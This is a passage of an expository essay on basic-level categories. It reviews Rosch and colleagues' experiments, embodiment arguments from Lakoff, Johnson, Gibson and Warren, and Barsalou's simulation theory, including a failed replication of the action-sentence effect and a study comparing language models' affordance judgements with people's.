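# Basic-level categories, the human body and agreement between minds

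## The basic level and how it was found

Any object has many correct names. A chair at the kitchen table is also a kitchen chair, a piece of furniture, a wooden object and somebody's property, but when asked what it is, nearly everyone says "chair". Psychologists call the level of *chair* and *dog* the basic level, and since the 1970s they have found that people favour it in more than naming. People usually recognise things fastest at this level, and children learn its words first. It is also the most general level at which people handle all the members of a category in much the same way. Theorists disagree about why people favour it. Some trace the preference to the human body, since people sit on chairs and bend their knees the same way each time. Others trace it to regularities in the world that any good learner would pick up, with or without a human body.

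A category is a set of objects that people treat as equivalent. A taxonomy is a system of categories in which each one sits wholly inside a larger one, as kitchen chairs sit inside chairs and chairs inside furniture. The superordinate level is the more general level above the basic one (furniture, vehicle, tool), and the subordinate level is the more specific one below it (kitchen chair, sports car, claw hammer). An attribute is any property that people list for a category, whether a part, a look or a use.

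Some uses depend on the user's body. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun *affordance* for an action that an object makes possible for a creature with a given body. In *The Theory of Affordances*, he gives the example of a seat. A surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, rigid, large enough and about knee-high. Since a child's knees are lower than an adult's, a good seat for one may be a poor seat for the other. Gibson thought a person could see an affordance without sorting the object into a category. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and a person can see all of these uses without deciding what to call it.

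The puzzle about names goes back to *How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (1958), in which the psychologist of language Roger Brown asked how adults choose among a thing's names when they talk to a child. The coin in his pocket, for example, was a dime, but also money, a metal object and a particular 1952 dime. Adults do not simply pick the shortest or most common word, because they say *pineapple* even though *fruit* is shorter and more frequent in print. Brown proposed that the usual name is at the "level of usual utility", where it groups things as people need them grouped. Spoons, for example, are interchangeable with one another but not with forks. The level can differ between groups of people. For example, a dog's owners call him Prince, while their neighbours call him a dog.

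Brent Berlin, who studied how peoples around the world name plants, had gathered evidence that the first plant names in a language pick out genera such as oak and maple. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) took up that idea but wanted firmer evidence than a fieldworker's mention of a few shared features, and wanted it for manufactured things as well as plants. They defined the basic level in the first four of their twelve experiments and examined its implications for perception, children and language in the other eight.

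### Four measures

Rosch and colleagues first needed taxonomies on which ordinary English speakers agreed. They started from common concrete nouns and kept an item only if five judges all gave it the same superordinate and all listed at least two common subordinates for it. Nine taxonomies met these criteria: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each had one superordinate name, three names at the supposed basic level and six subordinate names, for a total of 90 names. They placed the basic level by intuition for manufactured things and followed Berlin for trees, fish and birds, placing it at the level of oak, trout and sparrow.

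In the first experiment, 200 students each saw the names of nine categories, all from one level, and had little more than a minute to list the attributes of each. Twenty students worked on each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Seven other students then reviewed the lists, and the experimenters added or removed an attribute only when all seven agreed. After that correction, furniture had no common attributes. Chairs had legs, a seat, a back and arms, were comfortable and wooden, and held people. The students added nothing for kitchen chairs, and for living-room chairs only that they were large and soft and had a cushion.

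Lists of this kind might reflect how people store words rather than what the objects are like. To check, Rosch and colleagues paid two people to find 20 real or pictured examples each of guitars, apples, hammers, fish and so on, in homes, supermarkets, hardware stores, books and an aquarium, and to list what they saw. Their lists matched the earlier ones almost perfectly. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch later raised a different problem, which is that observers need prior knowledge to identify some of the attributes. "Seat" means little as an attribute until one knows that the object is a chair, and "you eat on it", said of a table, depends on knowing a good deal about people and their habits.

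The second experiment bears most directly on the body. Another 200 students received the same names, again with 20 students to each name. They watched the experimenter mime riding a bicycle and practised on the names of movements. They then had three minutes per name to write down, in as much detail as they could, the muscle movements they make when they use or interact with the thing. The results were mostly written descriptions of imagined movements. To make these comparable, the coders split each description into its main activities, such as sitting on a chair or picking it up and carrying it. Within each activity, they noted each body part and what it did, in order. Two students counted as having described the same movement only if the same part made the same movement at the same point in the same activity. For example, bending the knees between turning one's back to the chair and touching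 down on it counted as a different movement from bending them later to put one's feet up on a desk. The tally included only movements that at least four students had given. Three independent coders agreed at least 88% of the time on each of a sample of nine descriptions.

The table gives the number of attributes (after the judges' corrections) and movements that members of a category shared, for the six taxonomies other than trees, fish and birds. The basic and subordinate figures are averages over the categories at each level.

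| Taxonomy | Attributes: superordinate | basic | subordinate | Movements: superordinate | basic | subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Musical instruments | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |

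The only movement common to furniture was scanning it with the eyes, and the only two common to tools were grasping with the hand and grasping with the fingers. For chairs, the students described a much longer sequence: turn the head and body, position the feet, bend the knees, reach out and touch the chair, bend at the waist, make contact, release the weight, straighten and lean back. Their descriptions of kitchen chairs left out turning the head, and those of living-room chairs added sinking the body, but differences this small look like chance.

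Both counts jump at the basic level, and going down another level adds little. Rosch and colleagues therefore defined the basic level as the most inclusive level at which members of a category share many attributes and movements. Vehicles fit this pattern least well, since the students knew five more things about specific types, such as sports cars and city buses, than about cars and buses in general.

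To check imagined movements against real ones, Rosch and colleagues had four students, who did not know the purpose of the study, sit down on a chair, eat a small bunch of grapes, put on a sock and hammer a nail in front of their class. The class wrote down what it saw. For three of the four actions, the observers' descriptions included every movement in the imagined version. They also added an average of 2.7 movements to an original 19, all of them finer details of actions already on the list. This is decent support for the imagined movements, but it covers only four actions and relies on people's descriptions rather than measurements of moving limbs. The students described sitting on a chair quite differently from sitting down in a car, so they were not just giving the meaning of a verb.

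The result does not settle whether common movements produce the category or only accompany it, since objects of similar build require similar handling. Rosch and colleagues said that for their purposes it did not matter whether material attributes or action sequences were more fundamental. They also limited the claim about movement to concrete objects used in concrete ways. The hand movements a person makes with a bank cheque, for example, have little to do with the cheque's purpose.

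Both experiments depended on language, so the other two used pictures. For 16 basic categories, four each of clothing, vehicles, animals and furniture, Rosch and colleagues collected at least 100 pictures per category, discarded those taken from an unusual angle or with something in the way, and drew four at random from the rest. They traced the outlines, made them the same size, laid them over one another in pairs and used a computer to calculate the ratio of overlapping to non-overlapping area. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, outlines overlapped more within a basic category (two cars) than across a superordinate one (a car and a motorcycle), and the one exception was the smallest of the 16 differences. In the six categories where the random draw included two subordinate kinds, such as sports cars and sedans, overlap was usually higher again within a kind, but by much less.

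In the fourth experiment, they merged pairs of outlines by drawing a new line midway between the two, and asked 40 students to identify the result. Half of the students saw merged pairs from one basic category, such as two chairs. They picked the right superordinate from a list of eight for 27 of the 32 drawings, and gave the right basic name for 25. The other students saw mixtures such as a chair and a bed, and picked the right superordinate for 11 of 32. This was better than chance only because they could sometimes recognise one of the two objects. When they recognised neither, their choices were no better than guesses, so there is no average furniture shape that looks like furniture. Within a basic category, merged objects of the same subordinate kind were no easier to identify than merged objects of different kinds.

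### Trees, fish and birds

Three of the nine taxonomies did not give the expected results. The students listed 10 attributes for trees in general and an average of only 11 for maples, birches and oaks. For fish the figures were 8 and 9.7, and for birds 14 and 16. Movements showed the same pattern, and in two of the three taxonomies the students listed more movements for the supposed superordinate than for the categories below it. Fish in general had 17, for example, compared with 13 for bass, trout and salmon. For these students *tree* was a basic-level word like *chair*, and *oak* was a subordinate like *kitchen chair*. The basic level was one step higher than Berlin and other ethnobiologists would have put it.

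One possible explanation is that the ethnobiologists were wrong about the plants. Across all North American species, oaks and maples overlap in the shape of the tree, the leaf and the seed. Berlin replied that the people who make up a folk taxonomy live in one place and meet only a few varieties of each genus, and those may well be distinct. Rosch and colleagues came to think that two basic levels are possible in such taxonomies, and that their city-dwelling students did not know enough about trees to have the lower one. They pointed out that English has many single words for genera of birds, fish and trees but far fewer for kinds of shirt or hammer, which suggests that earlier speakers did divide plants and animals mainly by genus.

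They had not varied their subjects' expertise, so this remained a conjecture. It still counts against any very simple theory, because Berlin's informants and the Californian students had the same kind of body. If they divided up trees differently, the difference must come from what grew around them and what they knew or cared about.

### Eight follow-up experiments

If the basic level is the highest at which things look alike, it should also be the highest at which a person can form a mental image of the category as a whole. Rosch and colleagues tested this indirectly. They flashed a card for a fifth of a second, behind a patterned screen that made it hard to see, and students said whether the picture of an object was on the left or the right. Students who first heard the basic name, such as "chair", were right 90% of the time, against 88% with the subordinate name and 69% with the superordinate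 name, such as "furniture", which helped no more than hearing no name. In a related experiment, students judged whether two pictures were physically identical. Hearing the basic name beforehand cut the average response time to matching colour photographs from 601 to 554 milliseconds. The subordinate name gave a similar gain, and the superordinate name gave none.

In all the experiments so far, the subordinate level had done about as well as the basic level, but the two differed in how quickly people recognized objects. Students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds with basic names, 591 with superordinate names and 659 with subordinate names. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognize an object as, say, a chair, and need further processing to recognize it as furniture or as a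 kitchen chair.

That conclusion has not always held up. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* reports experiments in which people had to respond as soon as they spotted a target in photographs of natural scenes. They were 40 to 65 milliseconds faster on average, and no less accurate, when the target was any animal than when it was a bird or a dog. Unlike in Rosch's task, the photographs showed whole scenes rather than isolated objects, viewers looked for one category throughout a block of trials, and they heard no name before each picture. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always recognize a dog as a *dog* before they recognize it as an *animal*, and speed is probably the least secure of the advantages claimed for the basic level.

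The evidence from children is stronger. Earlier researchers had found that young children were bad at sorting by kind, but they had nearly always used sets that could only be sorted at the superordinate level, such as a sock with a shirt. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds three pictures at a time and asked for the two that were the same kind of thing. The children chose correctly 99% of the time when shown two cats and a vehicle, but only 55% of the time when shown two different vehicles and an animal, where guessing would give about 33%. Four-year-olds got nearly everything right. The three-year-olds were not just matching words, because they could correctly name only 65% of the basic-level pairs that they sorted almost without error. In a harder version, children in kindergarten and first grade had to divide 16 pictures into four groups. All but two of them succeeded when the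 pictures could be sorted into basic categories, but only half did when the task required superordinate ones.

People also tend to use basic names when they talk about things. Students naming pictures gave the basic name at least 530 times out of about 540 in each of three conditions, even when the set included two kinds of the same thing and only a subordinate name would have told them apart. In further tests, students from the same population knew nearly all the other names. Rosch and colleagues also went through Brown's recordings of a girl he called Sarah, made for two hours a week while she was learning to talk, and found that nearly all the names for things in these nine taxonomies were basic. In another study, 30 three-year-olds produced 270 names for pictures, and all but one were basic. When the children made mistakes, they still used basic names, and several called the grapes blueberries.

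The last experiment concerned American Sign Language, which at the time seemed to have fewer fixed signs for concrete objects than English has words. Its users live among the same objects as other Americans, so the gaps in its vocabulary might show which names a language can do without. Four fluent signers, three of them deaf, went through the list of names. Leaving aside trees, fish and birds, they knew of a fixed sign for 90% of the basic categories, 33% of the superordinate ones and 8% of the subordinate ones. Rosch and colleagues called this study quite speculative, and it had only four informants, but the difference between the basic level and the other two is large.

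Outside the laboratory, people agree less on names than those students, who were nearly unanimous. Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020), in *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, collected about 36 names for each of 25,000 objects in everyday photographs. Agreement was high on average, but each object still received an average of 5.7 different names. One cake was called "cake" by 53% of people and "food" by 19%, with the rest using names such as "bread", "burger" and "dessert". In an older study, 83% of people had said "cake" for an idealised drawing. Some of this variety is unrelated to levels, since "dessert" classifies the cake by when it is eaten, not by how general a kind it belongs to. People also vary more in what they call an object when it is untypical of its category, according to earlier research summarised in *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023), a study of Mandarin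 speakers. Rosch and colleagues had expected something similar. They supposed that people see a beanbag chair first as a beanbag chair, because it doesn't look like an ordinary chair and people don't sit on it like one.

With those qualifications, a dozen quite different measures pick out the same level. They could have picked out different ones, with things looking most alike at one level, calling for the same movements at another and getting their first names at a third. Rosch and colleagues explained the agreement by the way attributes cluster in the world, which gives basic categories the highest cue validity (roughly, their attributes are the best guide to membership). Tversky and Hemenway (1984) explained it by parts, from which people can infer what a thing does. But Rosch and colleagues also granted that a dog, with its keener nose and differently built body, must find a different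 structure in the same surroundings. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) noted that it is unclear how far the basic level is set by the world and how far by the perceiver's mind. For an ordinary adult, having a seat, looking like a chair and being good to sit on nearly always go together, so these experiments do not settle why so many measures agree, or whether they would still agree for a creature that could not sit down.

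## The view that the human body sets the level

In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), the linguist George Lakoff argued that the measures agree because they all depend on the human body, and that a creature with a different body would not get the same results. A chair's mass doesn't depend on who uses it, but a chair is comfortable, easy to pick up and good to sit on only for a creature that perceives, grasps and sits roughly as people do. Lakoff called properties of the second sort *interactional*, because an object has them only in relation to a creature that deals with it in a certain way. He argued that the properties that make a category basic are interactional, which would mean that a list of what chairs have in common partly describes people.

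In *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of their book *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson extended the argument, starting with colour. A banana looks much the same yellow in daylight and under a tungsten bulb, although the light reaching the eye is quite different. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can also look the same red. So a colour word cannot simply name a wavelength or a property of a surface. The colour people see also depends on three kinds of light-sensitive cone cells in the eye and on the brain circuits behind them. But the surface and the lighting limit what people can see, so they do not make colours up. Lakoff and Johnson think the same is true of every quality of things as people know them, and that the kind of body people have shapes which concepts and categories they can form at all.

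Lakoff and Johnson then apply the idea to the basic level, which they characterise by four conditions taken from Berlin and Rosch: a shared mental image, a shared overall shape, shared movements and a large store of knowledge. They conclude that the basic level is where people "interact optimally with their environments", given their bodies, brains and surroundings. Lakoff (2012) later wrote that "you need the brain and body to understand the meaning of" words such as *chair* and *car*.

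Some of these conditions depend on the human body much more than others. Sitting down takes hips and knees. Seeing an overall shape takes eyes and a brain, which many animals with very different limbs also have. Knowing a lot about cars may take neither hands nor knees. Lakoff and Johnson count the brain as part of the body, which makes it easy to show that human concepts are embodied. They grant that this is trivial in one sense, since every human thought occurs in neurons. The more interesting question is whether having hands, knees and a certain height affects those concepts.

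Lakoff and Johnson also concede a good deal to the other side, writing that for basic-level objects the link between human categories and the divisions in the world is "quite accurate". They explain this with Tversky and Hemenway's idea that how a thing looks, how people handle it and what it can do all depend on how its parts fit together. Elephants and giraffes have evolved distinct shapes that suit their different ways of life, and human perception has evolved to notice such shapes. But Lakoff and Johnson reject the idea that the mind copies a single set of ready-made categories from the world. Their view therefore allows that a creature with another kind of body could notice many of the same divisions.

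### Attributes that presuppose people

Rosch had already moved partway toward this view. When she first planned the experiments of 1976, she thought of attributes as inherent in the world. Given senses that could detect wings and feathers, it was a fact that the two occurred together. By 1978, in *Principles of Categorization*, she was less sure. Some attributes, such as "seat", seem to presuppose a human user. She also worried about "large" as an attribute of pianos. A piano is large for a piece of furniture but small next to a building, so anyone who called it large seemed to have classified it already, which is a difficulty for a theory that derives categories from attributes. Rosch suspected that cultures also adjust their attributes to make their categories look more distinct, until the system drifts too far from the facts and has to change. She admitted that this gave a scientist no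 clear place to start.

She did not conclude that people invent the structure they find. For a creature able to sit, things that look like chairs are more likely to be good for sitting on than things that look like cats. The creature's body explains why "good to sit on" is an attribute at all, but which objects have it and what else they share also depend on the objects.

Looking for a firmer starting point, Rosch turned to everyday events. She asked students in a seminar to list what they had done on a particular day. They listed events like making coffee or taking a shower, and never anything as small as picking up the toothpaste tube or as large as getting out of the house in the morning. The names of these events went most easily with superordinate words, since people get dressed in *clothes*. But the steps within an event called for basic-level words, because people put on trousers,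 a sweater and shoes. This suggests that human action might select a level that is as specific as people need to be to carry out the next step of an ordinary task. Rosch described the work as more like a pilot study, and it relied on the students' introspection. Getting dressed also depends on what people in a given place wear, so even a firm result would not have isolated the body's contribution.

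### Stairs, legs and doorways

Gibson's idea of affordances makes the body's role easier to measure. He argued that the properties that matter for action have to be measured relative to the animal. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, for example, because the object's opposite surfaces must be closer together than the span of the hand. Similarly, a pond's surface supports a water bug but not a person. Gibson described an affordance as "equally a fact of the environment and a fact of behavior", which is close to what Lakoff later meant by an interactional property.

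In 1984 the psychologist William Warren tested the idea on stairs. He proposed that when people judge whether they can climb a step, what counts is the ratio of the riser (the vertical height of the step) to the length of their own legs:

step ratio = riser height ÷ leg length

Warren compared tall and short people. The highest step that looked climbable was higher for tall people, but it was 0.88 of leg length for both groups. That is about 70 centimetres for someone with 80-centimetre legs and about 84 for someone with 95-centimetre legs, so a 77-centimetre step would look climbable only to the person with longer legs. Warren also measured how much energy people used in climbing and found that the most efficient riser height was about a quarter of leg length, which was also the height people preferred when they judged by eye. Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009), in *The affordance of barrier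 crossing in young children exhibits dynamic, not geometric, similarity*, describe his explanation that each segment of the leg makes up the same share of its length in tall and short adults.

Later researchers found the same limit of 0.88 in children aged six to ten but a lower one in older adults, who tend to have weaker and stiffer legs, so the limit depends on more than leg length. Snapp-Childs and Bingham asked 11 four-year-olds, 11 six-year-olds and 10 adults to step over a gap, over a foam obstacle and up onto a platform. They scaled each barrier to between 20% and 25% of the person's leg length. The four-year-olds still lifted their feet proportionally higher than the adults did, so body proportions alone did not determine clearance. The four-year-olds' clearance also varied more from one attempt to the next. Across all the groups, the average clearance was roughly twice this variability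 plus a small constant. The children left a bigger safety margin because they had less control over their feet. Adults also leave a margin at doorways. They start to turn their shoulders when the opening is narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width, which leaves room for the body to sway.

Warren thought that critical points like these could provide a natural basis for perceptual categories, and they do sharply separate the steps a person can climb from those they can't. But this boundary doesn't match the category *step*, because low walls and sturdy crates are also climbable and very high steps are not. The body can therefore set sharp boundaries that differ from those of people's ordinary names. This would not have troubled Gibson, who did not think that seeing what a thing affords required classifying it.

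### A break at about a metre

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, looked for a boundary that would apply to objects in general. They showed 528 people in China, mostly students, pictures of objects in groups of nine and asked which objects allowed each of 14 actions, for example which were "sit-able". The analysis covered 24 inanimate objects in seven size classes, with average diagonals from 17 centimetres to 53 metres. Each object had a profile of 14 numbers, which were the percentages of people who thought it allowed each action, such as 88% for grasping a hammer.

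They then averaged the profiles within each size class and calculated the correlations between neighbouring classes. A high correlation means that the two classes allow similar actions. Most neighbouring classes had correlations above 0.45, but between the classes averaging 77 and 146 centimetres the correlation fell to about zero, so knowing the profile of one was no help in guessing the other. Below this break, people mostly chose hand actions, such as grasping, holding and throwing, and above it they mostly chose whole-body actions, such as sitting and standing.

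Feng and colleagues concluded that the boundary coincides with the size of the human body. The match is loose, because they give the usual range of adult height as 140 to 180 centimetres, and nearly all of that lies above the break. The drop was also much clearer in comparison with the smaller classes (p < 0.001) than with the larger ones, where it was barely significant (p = 0.048, one-tailed). The list contained both hand actions and whole-body actions, so some division between small and large objects was likely from the start, and where it fell is more informative than the fact that it appeared.

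To test whether body size was responsible, they recruited another 139 people and asked each to imagine being the size of a cat or an elephant. They excluded those who reported an imagined height between one and two metres, which left 100. In the cat group, the break moved down by one size class. In the elephant group, it seemed to move up, but this was only a trend (p = 0.099 and 0.069 for the two relevant comparisons). Imagined heights in the elephant group also varied widely, with a mean of 4.5 metres and a standard deviation of 4.3.

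Feng and colleagues took this as evidence that body size causes the boundary. One of the journal's reviewers disagreed, since different people took part in each condition and the groups might have differed beforehand. Random assignment to the cat or the elephant version partly addresses this objection, although the people who judged as themselves came from a separate sample. Also, nobody's body changed, so the participants may have worked out what a cat could do from what they knew about cats. Feng and colleagues accept that conceptual knowledge probably plays a part, and they count the result against Gibson's view that people perceive affordances directly.

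In a small brain-imaging experiment, the researchers scanned 12 students as they judged whether they could grasp, kick, lift or sit on a bottle, a football, a bed and a piano. Two brain regions, one involved in recognising objects and the other in using tools, responded more strongly when the action suited the object, but only for the bottle and the football. The primary motor cortex, which helps to carry out movements, showed no such difference for any of the objects. With only two objects on each side of the boundary, it is hard to know whether size was the reason, and a reviewer said that 12 people could provide only pilot data. The journal, eLife, called the findings as a whole valuable but the evidence "incomplete", its label for work whose main claims are only partially supported.

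### A similar break in language models

Feng and colleagues also tested language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict words. These models had no bodies and received the names of the objects instead of pictures. The researchers ran each model 20 times to stand in for a sample of people. Two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed a dip in the same place as the human participants. The dip was shallower than the human one, and it was statistically significant for GPT-4 (p = 0.046) but not quite for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). Two older and smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no reliable dip.

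Feng and colleagues suggest that the boundary emerges once a model is good enough at language. That may be right, but some of the difference between the models could come from how Feng and colleagues tested them. They asked ChatGPT direct questions and counted the objects it named. For BERT and GPT-2, they used sentences with a blank and recorded the probability the model gave to each object's name as the missing word.

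If the dip is real, it is a problem for the strongest version of the body argument, which holds that a mind needs a human body to sort objects as people do. Lakoff could reply that sorting names by action falls far short of understanding what a chair is. He could also say that the models drew on the results of people's bodily experience. A reviewer similarly noted that written descriptions of actions are mostly about what people do, so the models may simply reflect the statistics of those descriptions. Feng and colleagues replied that they had used the models only to test whether the boundary could arise without direct experience of moving and sensing, not to confirm that it exists.

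They also speculate that ChatGPT has acquired a "virtual body schema", a sort of implicit sense of having a human-sized body. They report that GPT-4, when asked how big a body built for it should be, suggested the height of an average adult. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing might well give that answer whatever its judgements about objects were based on.

The result does not favour the rival view either, because a model that learns from people's descriptions has not found the boundary independently in the world. At most, the result shows that a mind without a human body can learn a distinction that depends on such a body, as long as people have written enough about it.

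### Which attributes exist and which level wins

Arguments about the body often treat two claims as one. The first is that a creature's body determines which attributes exist for it, and Warren's stairs are good evidence for this. Whether a step is climbable depends on the creature's legs, and nothing is good to sit on for a creature that cannot sit. The second claim, that the body determines which level of a taxonomy the creature will favour, does not follow from the first.

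The favoured level depends on how attributes are spread across categories. Rosch and colleagues traced the basic level to a compromise between predicting as much as possible about a thing from its category and ignoring differences that do not matter for the purpose at hand. An intelligent creature that cannot sit would have no use for "comfortable" as an attribute of chairs, but chairs would still have legs, a back and a raised flat surface, and would still differ from tables and lamps. The creature may also find uses for chairs that people have never thought of. If chairs still share many attributes with one another and far fewer with other furniture, *chair* may well remain the most useful level, even though the list of attributes has changed.

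A different body could still move the level if it changed the list of attributes in the right way. An animal the size of a mouse might treat chairs, tables and beds alike, as things to run under and hide behind. Furniture in general has those attributes, so if the animal had little use for the differences between pieces, it might do best with a single category. It could presumably still see that a chair and a bed have different shapes, so whether it used a single category would depend on how much shape mattered to it compared with use. Lakoff and Johnson's argument shows that the body has some influence on categories, but not that this influence outweighs everything else a creature can perceive.

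Feng and colleagues' boundary is also about attributes. It separates things that people mostly handle from things that people mostly sit or stand on, and both groups are far broader than *chair* or *hammer*. When people imagined having a cat's body, some objects moved from one group to the other, which is different from moving up or down a taxonomy. To test for movement up or down a taxonomy, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they would call a chair if they had a cat's body, as well as whether they could sit on it.

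## The view that concepts re-enact perception and action

In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a mechanism by which bodily experience could shape people's concepts. He argued that thinking about a thing partly re-enacts past experience with it, in the same brain systems that people use to perceive and act. Psychologists call this sensorimotor simulation. Thinking about a chair, for example, would partly re-enact the experience of sitting in one.

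### From experience to concept

Seeing a chair activates neurons in the visual areas of the brain, and sitting down activates others that control movement and sense the position of the limbs. On Barsalou's account, attention picks out one aspect of this activity, such as the chair's shape, and largely filters out the rest, such as its colour and position. The brain then stores a record of the neurons that were active for that aspect. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol, and the person need not be conscious of it. He uses "perceptual" broadly, to include the feel of a movement, emotions, and mental acts such as comparing two things.

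The brain then organises these fragments. Barsalou's main example is a car. When someone looks over a car for the first time, memory attaches the records of its doors, wheels and windows to a rough spatial layout of the whole. A second car reminds the person of the first, and the records of the second car's doors go in the same place in the layout. After many cars, this structure, which Barsalou calls a frame, contains a lot of information about how cars look, how their engines sound and how the pedals feel underfoot. The frame and the simulations it can produce make up a *simulator*. For Barsalou, having the concept of a car means having a simulator for cars.

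Thinking about cars means running the simulator, which reactivates some of the stored records. The result is always sketchy and often distorted. A person might simulate the driver's view on one occasion and the engine on another, but both count as thoughts about cars because they come from the same simulator. People also use simulators to classify things, judging an object to be a chair if the chair simulator can produce a good enough match to it. The simulator can then supply what the person hasn't perceived, as when someone sees a computer from the front and anticipates its rear panel and the feel of its keys.

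The same process lets people reason about what isn't happening yet. Barsalou imagines a diner who wants to hide from someone entering a restaurant. By simulating the action, the diner can tell that a newspaper would cover a face but a matchbook would not. This works only if the simulation preserves the affordances of the real objects.

### Cameras and codes

Philosophers and psychologists had long objected that theories like this treat the mind as a camera. A photograph of a picnic records the light at each point, but it doesn't classify anything as a tree or a watermelon. Combining a photograph of snow with a photograph of a ball also doesn't produce the concept of a snowball. Barsalou agreed that a theory of concepts has to explain how people classify things and combine concepts. His answer depends on the brain storing aspects of experience separately, which lets it combine simulators into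 more complex ones, and combine those again.

He also needed to distinguish a type, such as the kind *chair*, from a token, such as a particular chair by the window. In his theory, a person who applies the chair simulator to an object in view links the type to the token. That link amounts to a judgement that the object is a chair, which, unlike a photograph, can be false.

The rival view is that people think in amodal symbols, which belong to no particular sense. The brain translates what it perceives into a separate code, much as the word "chair" stands for chairs without looking like one. A psychologist might write the concept of a chair as a list of features such as seat, back and legs. The words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red", and the same would be true of the amodal symbols for these colours. Barsalou granted that such codes are very good at combining concepts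 and distinguishing types from tokens. But he objected that nobody had explained how the brain translates perception into the code, or how it gets from the code back to things in the world. He also thought that amodal theories could explain almost any finding afterwards but predicted few in advance.

If Barsalou is right, creatures with different senses and limbs will have different concepts of the same objects, because their concepts consist of records from different perceptual and motor systems. He called this *variable embodiment*. Such creatures might still favour the same level of category, and Barsalou stated that his theory does not address how people divide the world into categories. A person could have simulators for furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. One could extend the theory by supposing that a single simulation can resemble most chairs but that none can resemble both a chair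 and a lamp. That would fit the finding of Rosch and colleagues that merged outlines of different pieces of furniture look like nothing in particular. However, the explanation would then depend mostly on how similar the objects are, and a mind that used an amodal code could use that similarity too.

### Does the activity come before or after understanding?

Some of the evidence for simulation comes from property verification, a task in which people read the name of a thing and a property and say whether the thing has that property. In 2003 Diane Pecher and colleagues, including Barsalou, found that people were slower to confirm that a blender is loud just after confirming that cranberries are tart than just after confirming that leaves rustle. Switching from taste to hearing seemed to take time, as it does in perception. One would not expect this delay if all properties were represented in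 one amodal code.

But people might get the same result from their knowledge of words. Louwerse and Connell (2011) showed that statistics about which words occur together can roughly sort properties by sense, since words for sounds tend to occur near other words for sounds. In their property-verification experiment, these statistics best explained people's fast responses, while the senses involved best explained the slower ones. This suggests that people start with quick verbal associations and simulate when they take longer.

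Barsalou also cited evidence from the brain. Damage to visual areas can impair people's knowledge of birds, and damage to areas for movement and touch can impair their knowledge of tools. In healthy people, the areas for movement and touch are highly active during tasks that involve thinking about tools, and visual areas are highly active when the tasks are about animals.

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza replied in *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis* (2008) that such activity may follow understanding rather than constitute it. A person might understand "hammer" through an amodal concept, and activation might then spread to the motor system. They compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but did not recognise the bell by salivating. They accepted that sensory and motor information enriches concepts when people use them, but denied that concepts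 consist only of such information.

This is a serious problem for the brain-imaging evidence, which shows that motor areas are active but not what the activity contributes. Evidence from brain damage is harder to dismiss, because losing a by-product should leave understanding intact. But the cases conflict. Mahon and Caramazza pointed to patients with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, who can no longer use certain objects properly but can still name them and say what they are for. Strokes also seldom damage just one system, so people born without hands may provide a cleaner test.

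### The action-sentence compatibility effect

The best-known behavioural evidence for motor simulation came from a 2002 experiment by Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak. They asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People responded faster when the movement matched the action described, such as a movement towards the body for "Art handed you the pen". In one experiment with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, and responses took about 1.8 seconds on average. Researchers took this *action-sentence compatibility effect* as a sign that people understand the sentence by simulating the action, which prepares the arm to move the same way. Several teams reported similar effects, but eight experiments in a later series of nine failed to find it.

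Morey, Kaschak and colleagues then tested the effect in 18 laboratories for *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). The team included both Glenberg and Kaschak, who first reported the effect. The researchers published their methods and predictions beforehand and said they would treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If the sentence made sense, they released the key and pressed another one, either nearer to the body or farther away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was how long they took to release the first key.

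After exclusions, the data covered 1,278 people, of whom 903 were tested at the 12 laboratories with native English speakers. For sentences about actions towards the body, these 903 took an average of 1,928 milliseconds when the movement matched and 1,929 when it didn't. For actions away from the body, they took 1,942 milliseconds when it matched and 1,941 when it didn't. The six laboratories that tested fluent non-native speakers found no effect either, and no laboratory had a statistically significant result.

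Morey and colleagues concluded that the result weakens one line of evidence but not others. They had tested only one version of the task. Other researchers had found signs of motor activity with different methods, such as training people to make particular hand postures, and brain imaging still shows motor activity when people process language. Their conclusion is fair, but Mahon and Caramazza's objection applies most directly to imaging evidence. The failure therefore makes the case for motor simulation depend more on findings that have another explanation.

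### A direct test on the basic level

Many defenders of simulation now think that concepts also draw on knowledge of language. On one such view, people can often rely on word associations, which are quick but imprecise, and use simulation when the task requires it. Van Hoef, Connell and Lynott (2023), in *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage*, applied this idea to the basic level. They proposed that the mind has no special middle level, and that people are quick to accept a picture as a dog because the experiences and words associated with the label "dog" closely match those associated with the picture. People are slower after "animal" or "Labrador", on this account, because the match is poorer.

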